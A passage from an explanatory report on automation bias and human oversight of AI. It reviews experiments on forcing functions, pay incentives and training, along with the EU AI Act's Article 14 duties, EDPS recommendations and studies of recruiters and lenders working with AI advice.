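#### Why the results differ

Forcing functions and explanations seem to work best when people can quickly find the error using the information in front of them. For example, they can see an overlooked ingredient in a photograph or a path that crosses a wall. A flawed plan is harder to judge because the reviewer has to compare it with the assignment and several hundred words of source text. A prediction of violence may be impossible to verify at the time.

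Checking also tends to take experts less effort. An experienced radiologist may recognize a harmless shadow at once, while a beginner has to study the image and may still be unsure. Experts should therefore gain more from a forcing function on a difficult task, if they weren't already checking. But there is little direct evidence for this, because 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

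This pattern is a reasonable explanation of the results, but it isn't established, because the experiments also differed in their participants, their forcing functions and how often the AI was wrong. To test it, researchers would need to use the same forcing function on cases that differ only in how easy the AI's errors are to verify.

### Paying people to be right

If people decide whether checking is worthwhile, they should check more when a right answer pays better. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 114 people, who earned 1 cent for each maze they solved correctly in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate.

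Half of the participants saw the highlighted path, which reduced over-reliance in this experiment too. Its estimated effect was larger than that of the bonus, so making the check easier may have reduced over-reliance more than multiplying the pay by fifty. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of pay, because everyone experienced both rates, and one cent probably seems less worth the effort to somebody who has just been earning 50 cents or expects to.

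In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

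Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

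The third experiment added immediate feedback and a payment for each correct answer. People performed better with both, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate than they were without one. Because both were added at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Payment and feedback probably work in different ways. Payment raises the value of a right answer, b in the rule above. Feedback shows people how often the AI is wrong, so it corrects their estimate of p. If someone believes that the AI is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 80%, a bonus may not persuade her to check, but seeing a few errors might. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during training, because they didn't want people's opinion of the AI to change during the main task.

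Paying people or giving them feedback doesn't help much if they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. For example, a larger bonus would not enable a beginner to read a difficult mammogram.

### From paid volunteers to employees

Organizations could introduce measures similar to several of these conditions, such as paying bonuses, giving reviewers feedback from audits, and setting a minimum time per case, as the 30-second wait did. The payments also gave participants a stake in accuracy, much as accountability did for the students in the cockpit experiments.

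But an employer can't easily copy these incentives. Vasconcelos and colleagues could pay participants for each correct answer because they had generated the mazes and knew the solutions. An employer uses reviewers because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. To pay for accuracy or give prompt feedback, it would have to recheck a sample of cases or insert errors on purpose. If it paid for something easier to count, such as how often reviewers overrule the AI, it would encourage them to reject good recommendations.

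Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in most useful products. The AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes and 25% of the meals. An employee whose system is wrong once in 200 cases has much less reason to check each case, and she may go days without seeing an error. The bonus that changed behaviour in the mazes might have no effect on her.

The studies also differed in length. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, too short for people to grow tired of a forcing function or learn to get past it. Drivers in the month-long Tesla study had time to learn when reminders would come and how to dismiss them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people also get used to repeated security warnings, although varying how the warnings look can slow this.

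Forcing functions also take up working time. A 30-second wait adds 100 minutes to a day of 200 cases. If the employer doesn't reduce the number of cases, the reviewer has to make up the time, perhaps by thinking less about each case once the wait is over. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only on the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time and reduce irritation, but it requires a way to predict when the AI is wrong, which was also the purpose of the traffic-light signals for doctors.

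Researchers can also choose whose answers to count. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people but excluded 49 who, in more than 55% of the questions, had tried to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. This makes sense in an experiment, since people who aren't looking at the photographs reveal little about how an interface affects those who are. But an employer judging whether a measure works has to include its least attentive reviewers, who may approve most of the errors.

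## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: how a law divides the work

An employer in the European Union that uses AI to rank job applicants will soon be legally required to assign a competent person to oversee it. This requirement comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

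A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It is also high-risk if its use falls in an area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, asylum or criminal proceedings. The European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

A developer can exempt its own system from the Annex III group by judging that it poses no significant risk of harm. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system meant only to support them. They would let developers claim the exemption only after checking the safeguards against automation bias.

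### What the Act asks of developers, deployers and reviewers

Article 14 requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under the 2024 text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the developer must enable reviewers to understand the system's capacities and limits, and help them remember that they may accept its output automatically or rely on it too much ("automation bias"). Reviewers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

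Article 26(2) addresses the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The reviewer is supposed to understand the system and intervene when necessary, but the Act makes the two organizations responsible for enabling her to do so. Neither provision places a duty on her.

| Who must act | Duty | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design an interface that allows effective oversight | Technical |
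| Developer | Provide ways to reject an output or stop the system | Technical |
| Developer | Enable reviewers to understand the system's limits | User, through instructions; technical, through the display |
| Developer | Enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias | User |
| Deployer | Choose competent people and see that they have training | User |
| Deployer | Give them authority and support | Organizational |
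| Deployer | Have two people verify certain biometric identifications | Organizational |

Neither article mentions the time a reviewer has for each case or the targets she has to meet. "Support" could include enough time, but a deployer could also interpret it as just a helpline.

### Two people for a biometric match

The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing camera images with a database of faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But according to the 2024 text reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception therefore covers uses in which a false match could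 lead to an arrest.

Two officers who check a match "separately" could still both accept the same error if each sees the photograph labelled "match", much as paired pilots did at a shared display. The Act doesn't require it, but a deployer could make the second check more independent by showing the second officer several similar faces without saying which one the system chose.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

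The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the law that incorporates the amendments, still requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, but nobody can yet judge the article by its results.

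A separate duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff working with AI know enough about it. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage such "AI literacy". Employers should therefore check the current wording rather than rely on older guides. Any change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) also requires reviewers to have the necessary training.

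The postponement also gives Europe's standards bodies more time to write harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that help developers comply with the Act. When Laux and Ruschemeier published their paper in 2025, these bodies had not yet published a standard explaining how to make reviewers aware of automation bias, and the Act gives no explicit guidance on this. The Act does require the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and those guidelines could also help.

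### Awareness as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat the awareness requirement as a duty to notify. A developer might put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and do nothing more. The flight-simulator experiments suggest that this would achieve little, because teaching people about the bias had only a limited effect on students and no detectable effect on professional crews.

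Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose a stricter reading. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, developers should have to take measures that reduce over-reliance. This interpretation is reasonable, but a court might not adopt it, because the provision on automation bias mentions only awareness.

Awareness can also make reviewers too distrustful. A developer worried about fines could fill the screen with warnings about the system's reliability, leading reviewers to reject more of its output, whether right or wrong. The additional mistakes would harm the deployer and the people whose applications were wrongly turned down. The Act names automation bias but no other bias, including algorithm aversion, and the legislative history doesn't explain why.

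There is still a good case for the Act's approach. The same law covers exam grading, asylum claims and medical devices, and a measure that helps in one area could do harm in another. A mandatory 30-second delay, for example, might be useful for a loan application but dangerous in an emergency department. Research on over-reliance is also changing quickly, so a law that prescribed today's best interface could soon be out of date. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge both points.

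They also suggest that legislators may have singled out automation bias because they considered it worse for a person to follow a machine's mistake than to reject a correct recommendation. Following the mistake hands the decision to the machine. On this view, some additional human error is acceptable if it preserves human control. People harmed by those errors, such as an applicant who loses a job offer because a reviewer overruled a sound recommendation, might disagree.

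Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Developers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and calls for the Act to require tests of human oversight. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A test would show whether reviewers catch errors, which a developer can't demonstrate by citing research. However, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost of testing on every high-risk system.

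### Proving over-reliance, and deciding who caused it

Suppose a rejected applicant sues because a recruiter followed a bad recommendation. The recruiter may have relied too much on the system, or she may have examined the application and made the same mistake herself. One decision will rarely show which happened. Researchers detect automation bias by comparing many decisions, usually in an experiment, and repeating the recruiter's work under experimental conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what information reviewers received and when they made each decision. A recruiter who approved 200 rankings four seconds apart, for instance, probably didn't read the applications.

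It may also be unclear whether the recommendation was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose developer considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the developer's test. But one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, and a difference this small could easily be chance. The reviewer might reasonably consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the developer's threshold.

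The division of responsibility also causes a problem because only the developer has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls the workload, training and incentives that affect it. If a tired reviewer accepts a wrong output, the two can dispute whether the deployer's staffing or the developer's interface was at fault. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together and require deployers to address the causes they control. That reading would be fairer, but the text doesn't clearly support it.

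Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may give deployers a stronger incentive. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can count as such a decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even if an employee can decide otherwise. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a deployer could comply with both articles of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The SCHUFA test depends on how much the machine influenced the outcome, so a reviewer who knows about automation bias but approves everything wouldn't be enough to avoid the GDPR's restriction.

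### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document is useful for working out what competence, authority and support might require, though it explicitly offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

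Its examples show how an organization can undermine these conditions while formally keeping a person in charge. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia, the automated system Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but their targets were based on how many they issued, and many went out without a proper check. Warning employees about automation bias would not have lifted the Polish managers' restrictions or changed the Australian targets.

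The EDPS therefore recommends organizational measures such as decent working conditions, enough time for each case, and protection for reviewers who override the system. It also warns against scapegoating reviewers. Training should include examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them, since research has found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. On the technical side, the EDPS recommends clear interfaces and explanations, though it acknowledges that explanations can also increase over-reliance.

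The EDPS cites Threat Image Projection, used in airport security, as a way to keep reviewers alert. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed them. This gives screeners practice with rare events and lets their employer measure how often they miss one. A deployer of hiring software could do something similar with fictional applications. The results would be better evidence of effective oversight than a signed statement that staff had read about automation bias.

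The EDPS also wants external audits to examine how much reviewers depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to investigate, but to establish over-reliance, auditors would also need to know what officers did when the system was wrong.

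Checking a sample of decisions afterwards takes less work than reviewing every case, but the EDPS notes that it finds mistakes only after they have affected people. The EDPS also insists that human oversight can't justify using a defective system. The policy scholar Ben Green argues that institutions should have to justify using a system at all.

The recommendations are sensible, but the EDPS doesn't rank them by cost or likely benefit. A small employer can't do everything on the list and gets little help choosing what to do first.

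### An experiment with professionals in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the harms it is meant to prevent, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could return any amount to the lender.

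The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict which applicants would perform well. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI did not receive this information. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

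The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had. Those with the generic one learned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This information is more specific than anything the Act requires developers to tell reviewers, though it differs from a warning about automation bias.

The warning didn't make participants more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very often. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same team, reports that even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

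| | Lending: average amount repaid | Hiring: average sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| Choices without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Choices with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The generic AI's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Choices with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Participants would have earned more by following either AI, although the advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers had no separate set of applicants on which to test the models. Without AI, the participants' choices were no better than random. They were experienced professionals, but experience in banking doesn't help much in guessing how strangers will behave in a game. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who have useful knowledge of their own.

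#### How the AI affected discrimination

Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The generic AI moved choices towards men and led participants to choose Italians less often. The team's conference paper says the shift towards men produced discrimination against women, but the results chapter of the full report says it reduced discrimination against men. The chapter also reports that a bias against women appeared among male participants.

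German participants still favoured German applicants when they used the fair AI. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

The conference paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits their low overall use of the advice, but the generic AI still influenced whom they chose. Participants ignored much of the advice that would have earned them more and didn't filter out the discrimination, so they needed to get better at telling which advice to follow. A general warning against over-reliance would probably have made them ignore even more of the advice.

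The participants also had little insight into their own behavior. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the rest to have followed its recommendations, and those with the generic AI rated it as fair as the others rated theirs. A deployer therefore can't demonstrate effective oversight by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

#### What the employer wants

Follow-up interviews suggest that organizational norms also matter. Participants said they generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

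Only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in these interviews, and the experiment didn't compare employers with different norms, so we can't attribute the choices of all 1,411 participants to company loyalty. But the experiment contained a realistic conflict, because the generic AI's recommendations earned more than the fair AI's. An employer who tells a reviewer both to maximize repayments and to prevent discrimination has to say which takes priority when a recommendation would serve only one of these goals.

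The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Requiring oversight can still help, since a reviewer may still catch an obvious error or hear an applicant's objection. But a deployer can't assume that giving somebody the power to overrule a system will make a biased system fair or keep a fair one fair.

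Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides and testing both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions for discrimination. A bank, for example, would compare the loans its system recommended with those its employees approved. If the recommendations treated two groups equally but the approvals did not, the bank would need to examine the overrides, and a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem.

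## What the evidence shows about each level, and how the levels affect one another

Researchers have tested changes to interfaces far more often than changes to staffing, targets or rules, so the three levels are hard to compare. The table lists the main measures from the seven cases.

| Level | Case and measure | Evidence | Effect | Followed for | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Driver assistance: 90 minutes of training | Field observation, no untrained group | Unknown | One month | Drivers still took their hands off the wheel more often |
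| User | Flight decks: lessons about automation bias | Lab experiments | Fewer commission errors among students, no detectable effect on crews | Simulator sessions | Omission errors did not fall |
| User | Air defence: new training after 2003 | An insider's account | Similar errors still occurred in tests | Up to 14 years | Courses stayed short and operators moved on |
| User | Diagnosis: 20-hour course on AI | Randomized trial, but everyone took the course | Unknown | 75 minutes | Wrong advice still lowered scores by 14 points |
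| User | AI Act: duty to make reviewers aware of the bias | None yet | Unknown | Applies from December 2027 | A notice in the manual might satisfy it |
| Technical | Driver assistance: attention reminders | Field observation | Escalated alerts fell by 64%, first reminders rose by 26% | One month | Drivers dismissed reminders with a nudge |
| Technical | Flight decks: hard limits and stall warnings | Accident inquiry | Not measured | One accident | The limit failed with the speed data, and the crew did not act on the warning |
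| Technical | Diagnosis: traffic-light signal | Randomized trial | Scores 7.6 points higher | Six cases | The rating models may share the AI's errors |
| Technical | Interface experiments: forcing functions | Lab experiment | Acceptance of wrong choices fell from 64% to 48% | About 15 minutes | People seem to have rejected more good advice too |
| Organizational | Flight decks: a second crew member | Lab experiments | No clear advantage | Simulator sessions | Both people relied on the same display |
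| Organizational | Air defence: central permission to fire | Field history | Patriot fired no more missiles in that war | Still in force in 2017 | No enemy missile came to test it |
| Organizational | Post Office: helpline for shortfalls | Public inquiry and court judgment | False shortfalls still led to convictions | Over a decade | Staff treated each call as a separate problem |
| Organizational | Diagnosis: MASAI's reading procedure | Randomized trial | Interval cancers within the accepted margin, 44% less reading | Two years | Effect on reliance unknown |
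| Organizational | Interface experiments: higher pay for right answers | Lab experiment | Fewer wrong answers accepted | One session | An employer rarely knows the right answers |
| Organizational | AI Act: a person free to overrule | Experiment with professionals | Did not filter out discrimination | 12 decisions each | Reviewers also ignored useful advice |

Of these measures, only MASAI's procedure has been tested in a randomized comparison with real outcomes and years of follow-up. MASAI changed the software and the reading procedure together, so the strongest result in the table can't be attributed to one level alone.

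### Why organizational measures have weaker evidence

A researcher can show each participant a different screen and have results within days, but testing whether smaller caseloads reduce over-reliance would require many workplaces to let their staffing levels be randomly assigned and kept that way for months. The experiments on pay, pairing and freedom to overrule each tested one feature of an organization on people who didn't work there. The evidence on doctrine, targets, complaints and pressure from managers comes largely from accidents and field studies.

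Accident inquiries also cover mostly failures, because when an employer's reviewers have enough time and catch the system's mistakes, there is no accident to investigate. Investigators can therefore show that a rule or target contributed to harm, but not how often a better one prevents it. This makes inquiries weak evidence about the size of the effect of rules and targets, but it doesn't mean the effect is small.

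Nearly all participants in laboratory experiments were free to reject the AI's advice, and none had a manager who discouraged them from doing so. Researchers have thus measured the effects of forcing functions and explanations under fairly good organizational conditions, and the benefits may be smaller in workplaces without those conditions.

The way researchers classify causes may add to the imbalance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) groups the factors behind over-reliance on language models under the model, the system and the user. It mentions that organizations can encourage over-reliance by treating AI as authoritative, but it doesn't give them a separate heading.

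### What three reviews counted

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, from healthcare and other fields. Their list of measures that might reduce the bias covers all three levels and includes training, stressing users' accountability, moving the advice to a different place on the screen, updating the confidence shown with it, and giving information instead of a recommendation. They also found that workload, task complexity and time pressure affect the bias. The review is a useful record of what researchers had tried before modern AI, but because the measures come from different tasks, it doesn't show which would reduce the bias most in any one workplace.

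Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 newer studies with 19,774 participants, 9,000 of whom took part in a single study. They included only quantitative experiments published in journals, which excluded evidence such as the Patriot and Post Office inquiries. Most of the studies measured how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, while others measured how often people switched to the AI's answer or how much weight they gave it.

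Romeo and Conti are mostly negative about explanations and consider it more promising to get people to verify the output actively. In one study, 41 participants who screened chemotherapy prescriptions were no better at spotting wrong recommendations when they had several kinds of explanation. For user-level measures, the results suggest that what people learn matters. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice about wounds. In the study with 9,000 participants, people who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, whereas people who knew very little tended to avoid it and people who knew a lot had the best balance. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether a short introduction to AI increases over-reliance.

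The two reviews disagree about accountability. Goddard and colleagues list it among the measures that help, while Romeo and Conti, in the newer review, say it lacks empirical support. Their conclusion rests heavily on one experiment with 93 people and on an earlier review. It shouldn't outweigh the flight-simulator study, in which students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, but it suggests that telling people they are responsible is not enough.

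*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, statistically combined the results of 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse. This matters to anyone deciding whether to have a reviewer at all. It doesn't show how training, interfaces and organizational changes rank against each other, because the meta-analysis mainly compared ways of dividing the work, not remedies.

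### Experiments that changed two levels at once

Comparing two levels directly requires an experiment that varies measures at both levels on the same task. The maze experiment that varied both pay and the highlighted path came close to this. Its result favours the highlighted path, which is the technical measure, but the path made checking unusually easy, and payments of a few cents are not much like an employer's incentives.

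Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) combined instructions with display design in *Check the box!*, which Romeo and Conti cite on accountability. The 93 participants, mostly students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

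One group received basic instructions. A second group also learned that such systems make errors and that participants should check the information. A third learned that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards. Half of each group saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

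The warning about errors led to somewhat more checking. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of further detail, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in each task, while the basic group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly. Stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the choices.

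The display made little difference either. People shown the single score spent less time on the first page, which also had less to read, but they checked the other pages just as much and chose just as well. Kupfer and colleagues still advise against such scores, which goes further than their results support.

In the experiment, neither the instructions nor the display detectably changed the effect of the other. With about 15 people in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed such an interaction. The task was also too easy to reveal much improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

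The experiment also complicates Romeo and Conti's case for active verification. Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, but the warning made participants check more without improving their choices. People who check a lot may be more careful or capable, in which case getting others to open the same pages won't make them choose as well.

### A better system can reduce checking

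A technical improvement can change how users behave even if their training and workload stay the same. Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who receives a score between 0 and 1 from an AI and decides whether to interview an applicant. She can accept what the score suggests or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and making the effort subtracts C from that.

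If half of the applicants are suitable, the probability that an applicant with score s is suitable is

s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)],

where a is the AI's precision. The recruiter makes the effort only if this probability lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes more applicants outside that range, so she checks fewer of them. Working through the model with C = 0.1 gives these figures:

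| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications she checks | Wrong final decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 16 |
| 95% | 16% | 9 |
| 99% | 3% | 2 |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% makes the final decisions worse because she checks less, which does more harm than the better AI does good. At 99%, she checks almost nothing and the final decisions are at their best. These results depend on her checks never failing. If they often failed, checking less would do less harm.

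#### What the recruiters did

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They assessed four applications without AI and another eight, as practice, with whatever help their group had. After each one, they learned whether they had been right. The analysis covers the remaining 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

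| Help received | Correct decisions | Time per application | AI's advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds | – |
| AI with 75% accuracy | 75.4% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| AI with 85% accuracy | 74.4% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Nearly perfect AI | 84.8% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly took longer, spending about 11 seconds more on each application than those with the 85% one. But the two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better AI made recruiters less accurate relies on a second score, which also counted how confident they were. On that score the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.06).

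Together, the accuracy and the share of advice followed imply that recruiters rejected about 95% of the weaker AI's wrong recommendations, compared with about half of the better AI's. The 95% figure is puzzling because people who judged only 72% of applications correctly on their own would be unlikely to catch nearly every error. This part of the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

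Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues instead for removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who worked with it lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Removing people makes sense if accuracy is the only aim and the AI's accuracy is well established, but less sense if the reviewer is there to hear an applicant's objection or catch a rare, serious failure.

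Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in percentages. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording might explain some of the difference in effort. If so, a deployer could change how it describes a good system instead of giving staff a worse one.

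The experiment is decent evidence that people put in less effort with an AI they believe to be better, but poor evidence that their decisions get worse as a result. It doesn't justify deliberately choosing a weaker system, but a deployer that upgrades its software can't assume that reviewers will still catch the same share of errors.

### Workload can empty a forced step

A reviewer with too many cases can get through a forcing function fastest by typing anything plausible, or by looking at something else until the wait is over. The software then records the step as completed, even though the reviewer hasn't thought about the case.

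In one study described by Romeo and Conti, 40 people looked at a problem before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the researchers limited the time for each stage. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision. People trusted their own judgment more when they had more time for the first look. These effects were weaker in a spatial reasoning task, where people resisted the AI's suggestions more even under time pressure.

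The study didn't follow people through a working day, when a forced step would probably become a routine click. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. All three are common in a busy hospital. A more direct test would be to give the same forced step to reviewers with light and heavy caseloads and compare how accurate their answers are before they see the AI's. If those answers get less accurate as the caseload rises, the step is no longer making people think.

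This interaction also affects who should act, because only the deployer can give reviewers time for the step that the developer builds. A developer that sees reviewers rushing through the step might make it longer or harder to skip, which would add to the workload that made them rush.

### Training without evidence or authority

A reviewer can correct an error only if she looks for it, recognizes it and can reverse the output. Training can help her look and recognize, but it can't supply missing information or permission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information, while the sub-postmasters and some of the Polish employment advisers couldn't change the output.

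These are accounts of real organizations, and no study described here trained two groups of reviewers in the same way and let only one of them overrule the system. We can therefore only infer that training would have had little effect, but the inference is fairly safe, because reviewers who can't correct an output can't use their training to do so. They could still report the problem, but that helps only if somebody acts on reports.

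Kupfer and colleagues' participants were in a much better position because the evidence was a few clicks away and they could choose any applicant. A few sentences of warning were therefore enough to make them check more. If the system had displayed only a final score, people given the same warning would have had no evidence to check.

Authority alone doesn't help much either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could overrule the recommendations but had little information to judge them by. An employer that lets reviewers overrule recommendations therefore also has to give them such information, for example the original documents or feedback on earlier decisions.

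### Formats built for speed

The display that saves the most time at first may leave people less able to notice errors later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article summarizing his own research, Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports that people came to rely more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

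The article gives no numbers and doesn't describe the experiments, so we can't judge how large or lasting the effect is. The reported effect is consistent with the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, though that decline may have had other causes.

Spatola argues that deadlines, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for individuals to rely on the machine. If Spatola is right, the three levels can weaken one another. An agency that judges its staff by speed will tend to buy software that gives direct answers. Its staff then get used to accepting those answers, and the faster pace becomes the new target, which leaves them less time to resume checking.

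A short trial would miss this, because in the first week the direct-answer format would bring faster work and few errors if the AI was usually right. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and monitoring over-reliance once a system is in use. An agency choosing between two formats would therefore compare how many wrong answers staff catch after several months, as well as how quickly they finish cases in the first week.

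## How to decide which level to address first

An employer that can afford only one change may have to choose among training its reviewers, paying for a better display and hiring more staff. Several published guides differ on whether anyone can rank such measures in general. One policy scholar would first require the employer to show that it should be using the system at all.

Kahn and colleagues recommend one measure for each level: qualification standards that ensure users understand the system; a consistent design philosophy, with any departure explained to people who know the older version; and regular reviews to keep an organization's policies in line with its technology and priorities. They call these measures a starting point and don't put them in order. That is reasonable advice for a defence ministry, which can work on all three levels at once. But a clinic with a small budget could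 spend it all on qualifications and then find that its main problem was staffing.

### Ranking measures by type

Workplace safety has an established ranking. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, gives five ways to protect workers from a hazard, in order of preference:

1. Elimination, such as no longer using a toxic chemical
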